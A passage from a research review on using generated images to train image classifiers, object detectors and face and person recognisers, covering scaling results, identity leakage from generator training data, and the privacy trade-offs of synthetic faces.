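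Fine-tuning was probably essential. Two earlier teams used Stable Diffusion, an open generator, without fine-tuning it on ImageNet, and did not improve accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. But Imagen's fine-tuning used more than a million ImageNet photographs and 256 of Google's specialised chips. The experiment therefore shows what generated images can add for someone who already has plenty of data and computing power, but not what they can do for someone with a hundred pictures.

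### Quantity, variety and the photographs behind the generator

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*, measured how quickly a classifier improves as its training set grows. Over a wide range of sizes, its loss (a measure of error) follows a power law,

L ∝ (1/D)^k,

where D is the number of training images and k expresses how much additional images are worth. To take two invented values, if k is 0.3, doubling the training set multiplies the loss by 0.81, while if k is 0.1, doubling it multiplies the loss by only 0.93.

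Fan and colleagues generated 54 synthetic versions of ImageNet, each with 1.3 million images, using Stable Diffusion, Imagen and Muse without fine-tuning them on ImageNet. They varied the prompts and the guidance scale, a setting for how strictly a generator follows its prompt. Higher guidance gives clearer pictures but less variety, and lower guidance may give pictures that miss the subject. They scored each set for recognisability, by checking whether a strong classifier trained on photographs could name the class, and for diversity, by measuring how much the pictures within a class varied. Classifiers trained on sets that scored low on either measure performed poorly.

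Careful tuning raised k considerably, but the best generated set still had a lower k than the photographs, so the shortfall grew with scale. Much of it came from classes that Stable Diffusion could not draw correctly, where adding thousands more wrong pictures did little to improve the classifier. In some other classes, generated images scaled better than photographs. Classifiers trained on large generated sets also beat those trained on ImageNet photographs when tested on two collections of sketches and artworks. Deployed systems often face pictures unlike their training photographs, so the results on sketches and artworks may matter more in practice than the average result.

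Fan and colleagues also trained versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions and can then sort pictures by class name. With a million captions, CLIP averaged 9.9 per cent accuracy over 15 test collections when trained on photographs, 7.9 when trained on generated images, and 16.5 when each caption had both. With 371 million captions, the figures were 65.7, 48.8 and 66.1, so the gain from adding generated images to photographs fell from 6.6 points to 0.4. For ordinary classifiers, the team estimated that adding generated images is useful only when there are fewer than about half a million real ones.

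These comparisons leave out the option of searching the generator's training pictures, if they are public, for suitable photographs instead of generating imitations. In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches using Stable Diffusion and found that classifiers trained on retrieved photographs consistently beat those trained on generated images. Small flaws that a viewer would hardly notice damaged the details that separate similar classes. They argue that retrieval should be a standard baseline. Retrieval also matters for judging marginal uplift, since anyone who can download the photographs gains less from the generator.

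Retrieval is impossible when the developer keeps the collection secret, and Geng and colleagues accept that generated images are still useful in that case. Retrieval also fails when the right photographs do not exist, as with the muskoxen seen from above, but a generator is then likely to be weak for the same reason, as DALL-E 2 was. Geng and colleagues suggest that generated images may be useful for combinations missing from the collection, such as a familiar object in an unfamiliar setting, where the generator has learned both parts but no photograph shows them together.

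### Newer generators, worse classifiers

Image generators have improved greatly since Stable Diffusion first appeared. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) tested whether their images have also become better training data. The researchers, at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, compared thirteen open generators released between 2022 and 2025. Their real-only baseline used 500 photographs from each of 200 ImageNet classes. Each generator produced 500 images per class from a prompt containing only the class name. The researchers then trained a new ResNet-50 on each set of 100,000 images and tested it on 50 unseen photographs per class.

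The table gives results for six of the generators. It also shows how well each classifier did on new pictures from its own generator, and how well a detector trained on the same images did on real photographs.

| Training images | Released | Accuracy on photographs (%) | Accuracy on the same generator's pictures (%) | Detector, mAP50:95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | – | 73.0 | – | 20.2 |
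| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5 | 79.6 | 11.9 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | 30.5 | 83.2 | not tested |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4 | 92.6 | 11.0 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 2024 | 19.3 | 95.5 | 6.5 |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7 | 93.3 | 6.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9 | 97.9 | 3.1 |

The oldest generator produced the best training data and the newest produced the worst. A classifier trained on images from Qwen-Image recognised fewer than one photograph in ten, although it was almost perfect on Qwen-Image's own pictures. Accuracy on photographs also declined with newer generators for three other classifier designs. Newer generators scored higher on two standard measures of how well pictures match their prompts, and accuracy on photographs fell as those scores rose.

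The decline is uneven. Stable Diffusion 3.0 did better than its 2023 predecessor, and Lumina 2.0 beat the older FLUX.1 [dev]. Some of the lowest scores belong to sped-up versions that generate an image in four steps, such as Stable Diffusion XL Turbo at 10.3 per cent and FLUX.1 [schnell] at 16.1 per cent. Without these versions, scores still fall from 45.5 to 9.9 per cent.

### Texture, fine detail and variety

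To find the cause, Adamkiewicz and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time. They converted every image to a depth map, which keeps shapes and layout but drops colour and surface, and trained a classifier on the maps. To do the opposite, they used a classifier limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an object's shape. They also filtered the images to keep either the broad areas of light and colour (low frequencies) or the edges and grain (high frequencies). They treated the photographs the same way each time and measured the gap again. If bad texture were part of the problem, the gap should narrow when texture is removed.

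The gap did narrow on the depth maps, but it was much wider on the small patches. The filters similarly showed a larger gap in fine detail than in broad light and colour. Newer generators lay out a convincing scene but do not reproduce the surfaces that a network uses to tell classes apart.

Part of this loss comes from compression. Most current generators produce a compressed version of a picture and then decode it into pixels. The team compressed and decoded real photographs in the same way and trained on the results. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 73.0 to about 70 per cent, but accuracy on high-frequency images fell from 51.6 to about 37.5 per cent. The losses were almost identical for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, so compression helps to explain why generated images are worse training data than photographs, but not why the gap is wider for newer generators.

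Loss of variety is the better candidate. Adamkiewicz and colleagues used CLIP to turn each image into a point in space, so that similar images lie close together, and drew a small neighbourhood around each photograph. Density measures how many generated images fall inside these neighbourhoods. Coverage is the share of photographs with at least one generated image in their neighbourhood. If a class has ten photographs and a generator makes a hundred images that all resemble the same one, density is high but coverage is only one in ten.

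Classifiers did best when coverage was high and density was low. Many of the worst generators, like the one in the example, produced pictures crowded into a small part of the real range. Stable Diffusion XL and a few others scored low on both measures, which suggests that their pictures mostly fell outside the range of real photographs. The sample pictures fit these scores. Newer generators tend to put the object in the centre, in clear view, against a plain or blurred background, and some default to an illustrated look. A classifier trained on photographs usually recognises a generated goldfish, but training only on such pictures gives a classifier no examples of goldfish at the edge of the frame or behind murky glass.

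Later evidence suggests that generated images still differ from photographs. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) reports an experiment in which four state-of-the-art generators recreated eight whole ImageNet classes. A neural network then told the generated images from the photographs with very high accuracy, though people would find this hard. If the separation were perfect, a classifier could in principle be right on the generated images and wrong on the photographs, so good results on the first would not guarantee good results on the second. The researchers built such a classifier by deliberately mislabelling the photographs in its training set, but they note that ordinary training would almost certainly never produce one.

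### What detailed captions changed

Adamkiewicz and colleagues repeated their test with longer prompts. GPT-4.1-nano, a small language model, described each real training photograph in two or three sentences, covering the foreground, the background and the visible objects. Each generator produced an image from the class name and the description. With these prompts, coverage rose, density fell and the classifiers became more accurate. The generators that had done worst with class names improved most. Shapes and broad areas of colour improved clearly, but texture and fine detail hardly changed.

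The descriptions also had to differ from one another. When the team generated five images from each of 100 descriptions per class, instead of one image from each of 500, performance fell more for the newer models that did well with captions than for the others. Newer models seem to follow their prompts so closely that most of the variety has to come from the prompts, whereas Stable Diffusion 1.5 produces more variety on its own.

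The team points out that captions taken from real photographs are a best case, because someone replacing photographs with generated images has no photographs to caption. Someone supplementing real photographs can caption the ones they have, but a few dozen photographs yield only a few dozen captions.

Several choices in the study may exaggerate the decline. It used one low guidance setting for every generator, although Fan and colleagues found that the best range differed between models. Nearly all the images were generated at 512 pixels wide and then shrunk. In the Imagen experiment, generating images at 1,024 pixels instead of 256 had raised accuracy from 64.96 to 69.24 per cent, even though all were shrunk to the same size before training. The team did no fine-tuning, never mixed generated images with photographs, and tested no closed models. The result is solid for users who prompt an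 open generator with class names and train on the unfiltered output, but it is a much weaker forecast for the Fraunhofer or TNO teams, who fine-tuned FLUX on real photographs.

### Detectors with richer prompts and composed scenes

Detection studies have mostly used the generators in ways closer to those projects. In *High-Quality Proposal Encoding and Cascade Denoising for Imaginary Supervised Object Detection*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) started with a list of one to four objects. A language model expanded the list into a full scene, such as a woman playing with two golden retrievers in an autumn park. FLUX generated an image of the scene, and Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects named in a text prompt, added the bounding boxes. The team tested on photographs from Pascal VOC 2007, a benchmark with 20 everyday classes.

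A detector trained on about 10,000 of these images alone scored 44.85 mAP50. A baseline trained only on photographs from the 2012 edition of the same benchmark scored 68.16, and training on both sets gave 74.51. Adding photographs from the 2007 edition instead gave 77.80. The generated images improved the score by about two-thirds as much as the additional photographs did, although the photographs had the advantage of coming from the same collection as the test images. Even a detector that the team redesigned for generated data scored only 61.04 when trained without photographs, compared with 79.40 when trained on them.

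FLUX images thus helped as a supplement to photographs, after failing as a replacement for them when the prompts were bare class names. Chen and colleagues also added an older generated set, with simpler prompts and blurrier pictures, to the photographs, and it barely changed the score (68.14 against 68.16). But the new set had richer prompts and four times as many labelled objects as well as a newer generator, and any of these could account for the difference.

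Automatic boxes are a weak point in this method. When the team added random errors to the boxes, typically a fifth of the object's width and height, the redesigned detector's score fell from 61.01 to 52.57. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Object Compositions for Scalable and Accurate Learning*, avoid the problem by building scenes from separate objects. They used FLUX to generate 20 million single objects on white backgrounds, cut them out, and pasted between 5 and 20 into each new image. Another model generated a background and matched the lighting. The software had placed every object, so it could produce the labels automatically, as in 3D simulation.

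Huang and colleagues started from a detector already trained on 1.4 million labelled examples and tested it on LVIS, a benchmark of everyday objects with many rare categories. The table shows how different additions affected its average precision (AP).

| Added to the baseline | All LVIS categories (AP) | Rare categories (AP) | 35 specialised tests (average AP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.1 | 10.1 | 20.3 |
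| 20 million web images with automatic labels | 27.1 | 17.3 | 22.8 |
| 200,000 images with human labels | 30.6 | 21.5 | 21.4 |
| 50,000 composed images | 29.8 | 23.5 | 20.5 |

On LVIS, training on 50,000 composed images worked nearly as well as training on 200,000 that people had labelled. But Huang and colleagues had drawn their objects from lists that included the LVIS categories, and the same images added almost nothing on the 35 specialised tests. Composed images evidently help a detector learn the names and appearance of things it has rarely seen. Adding 100,000 of them to both real collections raised the score for rare categories from 23.6 to 29.8 but lowered the score for frequent ones from 40.5 to 38.3.

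A smaller experiment in the same study compared ways of placing the objects. Copying layouts from real photographs gave a score of 8.60, and scattering objects at random gave 9.07. Placing them in a 3D scene at plausible sizes, but in positions unrelated to their category, gave 10.03. Variety again helped more than realism, as the Dutch and Swedish defence reviewers had found in older studies.

### Conditioning, and the number of photographs

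How much conditioning helps depends on where the conditions come from. In *Understanding Trade-offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data*, Trabucco, Wani and colleagues (2025) compared text prompts with outlines as conditions on four detection benchmarks, one of which covers industrial defects. They trained a small detector on 32 to 512 photographs plus ten generated images per photograph, and drew half of every training batch from the photographs so that the generated images would not dominate training.

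When the prompts and outlines came from the few photographs in the training set, prompts alone usually worked better, because pictures generated from the same outline repeat the same arrangement. When they came from a larger pool of other photographs, adding outlines worked better, and the detector's mAP was on average 34 per cent higher than that of a detector trained only on real photographs, and up to 177 per cent higher. With only 32 training photographs, the average gain was 84 per cent. These are relative gains, so a 34 per cent gain would raise a score of 20 to about 27.

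Trabucco and colleagues used the larger pool to imitate a future method that could invent realistic layouts, but for now the pool consists of real photographs, which a user short of data does not have. Anyone who had them could label them and train on them directly, which was not done for the real-only baseline. The 34 per cent figure is a ceiling on what better layouts might achieve. The gains from prompts alone were smaller, but they are more relevant to a user with a few dozen pictures.

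Agarwal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Centric Data Synthesis for Category-level Object Detection*, varied the number of photographs over a much wider range and also tried 3D simulation. They wanted to detect toy cars, cans, snack boxes and ramen boxes in cluttered scenes. To make the generated images, they cut the objects out of real video frames and used a generator to fill in only the surroundings. To make the simulated images, they placed 3D models of the same objects at random in scenes lit from real panoramas. They trained each detector on only one type of image, with the same number of images for each detector.

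| Training images | Real video frames (mAP50) | Real cut-outs, generated surroundings (mAP50) | 3D simulation (mAP50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.7 | 41 | 38 |
| 1,000 | 17 | 42 | 40 |
| 2,000 | 35 | 39 | 45 |
| 5,000 | 41 | 44 | 42 |
| 10,000 | 47 | 41 | 43 |

In this replacement test, training on generated images worked better than training on real ones until the real set reached 10,000 images. The comparison favors generated images because real frames from the same videos repeat one another, and because the objects in the generated images were themselves photographs. The last two columns are more informative. Random 3D placement did about as well as the generator, so the generator added almost nothing over simulation for a user who can scan an object. This may differ for military vehicles, which few people can scan.

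In a separate set of runs, combining real frames with generated composites again helped, scoring 50.4 against 37.4 for real frames alone and 39.5 for composites alone. Agarwal and colleagues got better results in most cases by training on synthetic images first and real frames afterwards than by mixing them. With a fortieth of the real frames, this order scored 60.5, against 52.1 for the composites. By the time there were 10,000 real frames, synthetic images no longer improved the results.

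### Why some gains vanish

Across these studies, the gain from generated images depends more on the size of the real-only training set than on any feature of the generator. Generated images multiplied scores when users had tens or hundreds of photographs, but added only a few points with thousands and a point or two on ImageNet's million. The same holds within a single dataset. Trabucco and colleagues found gains of about 13 per cent on the classes that their detector already handled well and about 50 per cent on the hardest. Huang and colleagues gained 6.59 points in a segmentation test with only 1 per cent of a standard dataset's photographs, compared with an average of about 3 points with larger shares.

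When photographs are scarce, generated images help only if the generator can draw what is missing. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) reviews earlier work in which teams used nearly identical methods to generate pictures of skin lesions and got results ranging from harmful to strongly helpful. In one case, the generated pictures were often medically wrong and made diagnosis worse, but accuracy rose by 9 to 14 points after experts' feedback had corrected the generator. The review concludes that the quality of generation does not predict the benefit, and that the choice of which images to add also matters. The Fraunhofer team made this kind of choice when it filtered its painted pits.

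A specialised generator may also escape the decline that Adamkiewicz and colleagues found. *DermaFlux* (2026) directly compares a newer lesion generator with an older one based on Stable Diffusion. Classifiers trained on 6,000 images from the newer model did better than those trained on 6,000 from the older, and they still did better when each set was added to 2,500 photographs. However, the developers of the newer generator ran this test, and the two models may have been trained on different photographs.

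### An experiment to settle the question

None of these studies separates the effect of a generator's age from the effect of how it is used. Adamkiewicz and colleagues compared many generators under one crude recipe, while the detection teams used a better recipe with one main generator each. Testing generators of different ages with both recipes would separate the two effects.

A team could compare five open generators, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to a model from late 2026, on a detection task whose test photographs come from different places and cameras than the training photographs. A language model that has seen none of the photographs would write the same varied prompts for all five, and the team would tune guidance and picture size for each generator on a small validation set. The team would use each generator both off the shelf and after fine-tuning on the detector's own 32, 512 or 10,000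 training photographs. Each detector would then train on those photographs plus 10,000 generated images. The same automatic labeller would draw the boxes on all the generated images, and the team would check a sample by hand to catch its errors. All detectors would train for the same number of steps, so that larger sets would not also get more training.

Three random draws of photographs would bring the total to 90 detectors and about half a million generated images, fewer than the 2.6 million that Adamkiewicz and colleagues needed for thirteen generators and two kinds of prompt. The baselines would be the photographs alone, the photographs plus others retrieved from the web, and the photographs plus 3D simulation.

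If scores rose with the generator's release date in both versions, better generators would produce better training data, and the decline found with class names would be due to poor prompts and fixed settings. If scores rose only after fine-tuning, users would still be limited by their supply of their own photographs, and a new release would help those who already have some. If the newest model did no better than Stable Diffusion 1.5, or no better than retrieved photographs, withholding new generators would do little to limit the supply of training images, because that 2022 model is already on thousands of computers.

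## Generated faces and people for recognition

Generated pictures of everyday objects help most as a supplement to photographs, but in face recognition researchers want generated faces to replace photographs. Researchers built the large collections of real faces from web pictures without asking the people in them, and the creators of several collections have since withdrawn them. Generated faces would avoid this consent problem if they trained a recogniser as well as real faces do and exposed no real person. Recognisers trained on generated faces have come close in accuracy, but the evidence on whether those faces expose real people is less reassuring.

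### What a recogniser learns

A face recogniser turns each picture into a list of numbers, often 512 of them, called an embedding. An embedding can be treated as an arrow, and two arrows can be compared by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training moves the arrows for one person's pictures together and the arrows for different people apart. The system reports a match when the similarity of two pictures exceeds a threshold. Because the recogniser learns how faces differ in general, it works for people it never saw in training, and it can be trained on pictures of people who don't exist.

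A face recogniser learns which features distinguish people by training on many of them, and which features to ignore by training on varied pictures of each. If an invented man always smiles under yellow light, the recogniser may treat the smile and the light as part of his identity. CASIA-WebFace, the collection of real photographs that most researchers use as a baseline, has 490,414 pictures of 10,575 people. Builders of synthetic sets usually imitate its size with 10,000 invented people and 50 pictures of each.

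Wu, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation*, found that builders of synthetic face sets had neglected to keep each invented person's identity consistent. The five synthetic sets they compared with CASIA-WebFace had about as much variation in age, pose, lighting and facial hair. But in most of them, pictures labelled as the same invented person often showed different people, sometimes of a different apparent sex or race, so a recogniser trained on them learns from wrong labels.

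The usual score is verification accuracy, the share of picture pairs that a recogniser correctly identifies as the same person or different people. Half the pairs in each test show the same person, so random guessing would score about 50 per cent. Researchers average the scores from five tests. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) is the easiest, and most recent systems score close to 100 per cent on it. CFP-FP compares frontal and profile views, CPLFW varies the pose, and AgeDB-30 and CALFW compare pictures taken years apart.

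### From rendered heads to generated faces

*DigiFace-1M* (2022) used 3D simulation to render more than a million faces from 511 scans of real heads. Rendering keeps an invented person consistent from image to image, and Wu and colleagues found DigiFace about as consistent as CASIA-WebFace, a set of real photographs. But its people were the least distinct from one another of any set they compared, and its images look less like photographs. Training on half a million of them gave an average recognition accuracy of 83.45 per cent, against about 94.8 per cent for the real photographs. SynFace, a generated set from 2021, reached 74.75 per cent. DCFace, from 2023, combined an invented identity with the style of a real photograph and reached 89.56 per cent.

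Vec2Face (2024) and its successor Vec2Face+ generate a face from a recogniser's embedding. To invent a person, the software picks a random direction in the embedding space. Two random directions in 512 dimensions have a cosine similarity near 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√512, or about 0.044. A similarity above 0.3 is nearly seven standard deviations from the average, and Wu and colleagues could easily draw four million directions with every pair below 0.3. Varied pictures of each person are harder to make. Adding a little noise to a direction gave mostly frontal faces, and a recogniser trained on them scored 82.17 on CFP-FP. Fine-tuning for head pose and searching for other variations raised the score to 93.56.

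Mi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SteerFace*, worked on a subtler fault. Many face generators learn to redraw a photograph from its embedding, which also carries traces of that photograph's light and expression. The generator ties these traces to the person. DCFace's people smile too often, and faces from two newer generators have unnatural colours. During SteerFace's training, the software rotates each embedding c by a varying angle θ towards a random direction c⊥ at right angles to it:

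ĉ = cos θ · c + sin θ · c⊥

The part along c still identifies the person, but the random part changes each time, so the generator can't use it to predict the picture. This raised average accuracy from 91.84 to 93.72 per cent.

The table shows average accuracy on the five tests. It includes VariFace, which Yeung, Teramoto and colleagues (2024), in *VariFace*, built at Sony.

| Training images | Year | About 0.5 million images (%) | Largest set tested (%) |
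|---|---|---|---|
| SynFace | 2021 | 74.75 | – |
| DigiFace-1M, rendered | 2022 | 83.45 | 86.37 (1.2 million) |
| DCFace | 2023 | 89.56 | 91.21 (1.2 million) |
| Vec2Face | 2024 | 92.00 | 93.52 (15 million) |
| VariFace | 2024 | 94.05 | 95.67 (6 million) |
| Vec2Face+ | 2025 | 93.89 | 94.93 (12 million) |
| SteerFace | 2026 | 93.72 | 94.37 (1.2 million) |
| CASIA-WebFace, real | 2014 | 94.70 to 94.79 | – |
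| WebFace4M, real | 2021 | – | 97.23 (4 million) |

Each team trained its own recogniser, so differences of a few tenths of a point between teams mean little. Mi and colleagues report that their method outscored 18 earlier ones, but they did not compare it with VariFace or Vec2Face+, which had already scored slightly higher with half a million images.

Most of these generators are specialised models trained on face photographs that take embeddings instead of written prompts. Arc2Face is an exception. It fine-tunes Stable Diffusion, and it scored 91.73 with half a million images. Limits on releasing general image generators would therefore do little to slow this work.

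### Whether generated faces beat real ones

At equal size, none of these generated sets has beaten the real CASIA-WebFace set on the five-test average. VariFace came closest, 0.65 points behind. It passed the real set's average with 1.2 million images, and with 6 million it scored higher on all five tests. Vec2Face+ needed 4 million images to pass the real set's average by 0.09 points. With 12 million, it scored higher on four tests but still lower on frontal against profile views, at 94.80 compared with 96.91 for CASIA-WebFace.

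VariFace's result is the more surprising, because its face generator was trained only on CASIA-WebFace's photographs, yet its output trained a better recogniser than those photographs did. It did have outside help from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, which supplied labels for race, gender and age. Vec2Face+ learned from WebFace4M, a collection of 4 million photographs of 200,000 people, so WebFace4M is the fairer baseline for it. A recogniser trained directly on those photographs scored 97.23, making a little over half as many errors as one trained on 12 million Vec2Face+ pictures, so replacing such a collection with generated pictures would not improve accuracy.

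Recognisers trained on synthetic faces have mixed results on harder tests. IJB-C measures the share of matching pairs a recogniser accepts when it wrongly accepts one in 10,000 non-matching pairs, which is closer to real use than a test with equal numbers of each. A recogniser trained on 12 million Vec2Face+ images scored 88.28 per cent, above the 83.44 achieved with CASIA-WebFace but well below the 96.84 achieved with WebFace4M. On identical twins, it scored 50.15 per cent, no better than guessing, while training on the two real sets gave 54.17 and 64.20. Wu and colleagues suspect this is because the method for generating identities requires everyone to look different, which excludes siblings and twins.

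Wu and colleagues also found larger differences between demographic groups after training on generated faces. In one test that allowed one false match in ten, the recogniser trained on their smallest set accepted 82 per cent of true pairs of Asian women and 95 per cent of white women. After training on CASIA-WebFace, it accepted between 98.8 and 99.8 per cent for every group. Generated faces do not always widen these gaps. Yeung and colleagues balanced race and gender among the people they generated, and with 6 million images accuracy on African faces rose to 93.6 per cent, from 88.2 with the real set. The gap between African and Caucasian faces shrank from 6.3 points to 2.3.

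The FRCSyn challenges gave teams a common test for recognisers they trained on synthetic faces, either alone or together with real ones. Deandres-Tame, Tolosana and colleagues (2024) describe the second round in *Second Edition FRCSyn Challenge at CVPR 2024*. According to *A Comparative Study on Synthetic Facial Data Generation Techniques for Face Recognition* (2025), that round let teams use as many synthetic images as they liked. *Hybrid Generative Fusion for Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Face Recognition Dataset Generation* (2025) presents datasets of 10,000, 20,000 and 100,000 invented people, which took first place at each size in a 2025 contest.

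Adding generated faces to real ones brings a small gain at most. A model trained on CASIA-WebFace and a Vec2Face set of the same size scored 95.50, compared with 94.79 for one trained on CASIA-WebFace alone. In *Adaptive Adversarial Augmentation for Controllable Face Synthesis* (2026), a model trained on real and generated faces scored 98.83 on LFW, and one trained only on real photographs scored 98.88. Similarly, generated images add little to classifier training once a user has hundreds of thousands of photographs.

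Developers still need real faces to test their recognisers, though perhaps not for much longer. Borsukiewicz and colleagues ran 24 recognisers on 12 synthetic test sets and 7 real ones. The two best synthetic sets, MorphFace and Vec2Face, ranked the recognisers in nearly the same order as the real sets did. Ranking recognisers is easier than predicting how often one will err in use. The synthetic sets also agreed least with the real ones at the strictest setting, which allows no false matches.

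### Finding people across cameras

Re-identification means finding the same person across several cameras, usually by clothing and build because the face is too small or turned away. Researchers report rank-1, the share of searches in which the top result is the right person, and mean average precision (mAP), which in this task is averaged over searches instead of object classes.

Generated people have more room to help users who have no labelled footage from their own cameras, because a recogniser trained on real footage from elsewhere performs poorly. *Reinforcement-Guided Synthetic Data Generation for Privacy-Sensitive Identity Recognition* (2026) gives an mAP of 85.4 for a standard recogniser trained and tested on Market-1501, a real collection. In *A Dual-stage Prompt-driven Privacy-preserving Paradigm for Person Re-Identification* (2025), a recogniser trained on the same collection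 but tested on DukeMTMC, which comes from a different camera network, reached an mAP of 15.0 and a rank-1 accuracy of 30.7. The two recognisers and tests differ, but the drop is far too large for that to explain all of it.

The same study shows how to keep an invented pedestrian's appearance consistent across images. Stable Diffusion XL, guided by stick-figure poses, generates one large picture, and software cuts it into 42 equal pieces that all carry the same identity label. The software then cuts out each figure and places it on a background. Because the figures come from a single picture, details such as a coat don't have to be reproduced across separate requests.

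Generated people have not replaced real footage as fully as generated faces have replaced photographs. *Domain Generalization for Person Re-identification* (2025), a survey, describes weaker results on new cameras when models are trained only on synthetic data. It cites recent work in which models are trained on synthetic people first and then fine-tuned on a few real ones. The same order worked best for detectors of toy cars and snack boxes. 3D simulation also competes with generative models as a source of training data. *An Empirical Study of Validating Synthetic Data for Text-Based Person Retrieval* (2025) cites work from 2020 in which randomly dressed 3D characters were better training data than real collections for unfamiliar cameras. Agencies that run large camera networks already record the footage they need but lack the labour to match people across it.

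### The photographs behind the generator

A company that trains on generated faces never handles a real photograph, but the generator's developer did. *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2026) lists the real data behind nine synthetic sets. SynFace's generator was trained on 70,000 photographs, and Digi2Real's on 42.2 million, about a hundred for every face in the finished set. Many generators also rely on an existing recogniser to define an identity, and that recogniser was trained on photographs too. One version of HyperFace uses a recogniser trained on 42 million.

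The accuracy obtained from generated faces depends on the photographs used to train the generator. Mi and colleagues trained the same generator, without their rotation step, on three real collections. Its faces gave an accuracy of 91.84 per cent when it was trained on CASIA-WebFace, 91.83 on the ten times larger MS-Celeb-1M, and only 82.16 on FFHQ, a smaller collection with no identity labels. FFHQ probably did worse because it rarely shows the same person in many conditions. The most useful kind of source is therefore also the most intrusive, since it contains dozens of pictures of each named or numbered person.

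Someone still has to collect photographs to train a generator, but one collection can serve many users. The consent objection then applies to the few organisations that train generators, not to everyone who trains on their output. VariFace recommends against training recognisers on web-scraped faces, and says it used CASIA-WebFace only to compare its results with earlier work.

### Real people in synthetic sets

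A generator may also reproduce people from its training data. Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2021), in *This Person (Probably) Exists*, identified generated faces that shared an identity with a training photograph without copying it. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024), in *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, found real people in all six synthetic recognition sets they examined. They used a recogniser to compare every synthetic picture with every photograph in the generator's training set, then inspected the 1,500 most similar pairs by eye. In DCFace they easily found matches among the top 100 pairs, although its developers had already deleted pictures that were too similar to real ones.

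Almost all the pairs Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel retrieved were similar enough for a recogniser to declare a match at a setting that accepts one false pair in 10,000. This is weak evidence of copying, because half a million synthetic pictures and 490,000 photographs make about 245 billion pairs, of which about 25 million would pass by chance. The top 1,500 would therefore pass even if the generator had copied no one. The researchers did not rely on the scores. They discarded pictures of small children, pictures with no face and doubtful likenesses, and showed only examples on which several observers agreed. Their study establishes that leakage happens, but not how often.

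Borsukiewicz and colleagues show that similarity scores can be badly misleading. They applied the older test with five recognisers and found that nearly every picture in all nine synthetic sets "matched" someone in CASIA-WebFace and WebFace4M, even when the generator had been trained on neither. The share of HyperFace pictures that matched someone in a third collection, CelebA, was 0.3 per cent with one recogniser and 97.4 per cent with another. Wu and colleagues used a single recogniser and a fixed cut-off to remove leaks from their Vec2Face+ pictures, which weakens their claim that none remained.

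The replacement measure, called Scaled Overlap, compares generated faces with the resemblance that strangers naturally have. For each generated face, the researchers find the similarity x of the closest real face. They do the same for each real face, counting only other people. The score is

SO = 100 × ∫ f_S(x) F_R(x) dx,

where f_S describes how the generated faces' similarities are distributed and F_R(x) is the share of real faces whose closest stranger scores below x. Suppose three real people's closest strangers score 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and two generated faces have closest real faces at 0.35 and 0.45. The generated faces exceed one and two of the three real scores, which averages to a half and gives an SO of 50. At that value, generated faces are no closer to real people than strangers are to each other, and a higher value signals leakage.

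Measured on whole identities, IDNet (57.1), SFace2 (68.5) and CemiFace (93.3) scored above 50 against collections that their developers had used. The researchers then found that the last five of the 55 pictures of each invented person in CemiFace were copies of real photographs, which makes about 50,000 real pictures in a set of 550,000. Without them the score was still near 89, so the generated pictures leaked too. The other six sets scored below 50, a better result than the 2024 study suggested. But the score describes a whole set, and a set that passes may still contain a few recognisable people. Finding them still takes individual comparison and human inspection.

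Leakage of this kind exposes a face without a name. The source collection exposes people more, because it holds many pictures of the same person. The harm is greatest when the source was private, or when a developer relies on the word "synthetic" to avoid asking permission. Some information can also reach the finished recogniser. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Have I Seen You?*, examined 11 recognisers and identified the real collection behind the generator in 54.5 per cent of cases, though this does not identify individual people.

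### Sparing photographs and spreading recognition

A good synthetic face set can spare people from having their pictures scraped, a practice that European law now bans for building face recognition databases. It also makes face recognition cheaper and legally safer to build. Generating and filtering half a million VariFace pictures took about 15 hours. Making a system fairer by improving its accuracy on African faces reduces wrongful matches, but it also makes the system a better tool for tracking Africans. Armed forces and police are also interested in synthetic faces. The Luxembourg Army funded the leakage study by Borsukiewicz and colleagues, which cites a 2026 project on generating faces for policing.

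Both effects are smaller than they first appear. CASIA-WebFace dates from 2014, and training a generator on it does not help the people whose pictures are already in it. The benefit comes from avoiding new scraping, and it is not encouraging that the number of photographs behind a single synthetic set has grown from 70,000 to 42 million. Someone indifferent to consent has little need for generated faces. MS-Celeb-1M was withdrawn by its creators years ago, yet Mi and colleagues could still train on it in 2026. Borsukiewicz and colleagues used 24 ready-made recognisers for their benchmark, most of them trained on real faces, and a secret police force could start from recognisers like these. Generated faces therefore probably mainly help companies and public bodies that must obey privacy law, including some that would otherwise not have built a recogniser.

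Whether synthetic faces mainly protect privacy or mainly spread face recognition depends on what the organisations using them would otherwise have done. An organisation that switches from scraped photographs adds no new recogniser, but one that would have given up adds a recogniser and spares no photographs. Distributors of synthetic sets could help to find out, because researchers must request IDiff-Face and SFace2 through a form and write to the developers for MorphFace. A survey of these researchers could establish what they had used before, what they would have used otherwise, and what they built. A test should also compare the accuracy of recognisers trained on generated faces with that of the best ones the same people could already have downloaded, on searches through real camera footage. If most of them had been using scraped photographs, and developers of new generators reuse old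 collections instead of gathering larger ones, the main effect would be better privacy. If most were new to face recognition and could not have used a ready-made recogniser, the main effect would be more face recognition.

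## Simulated and generated video for tracking

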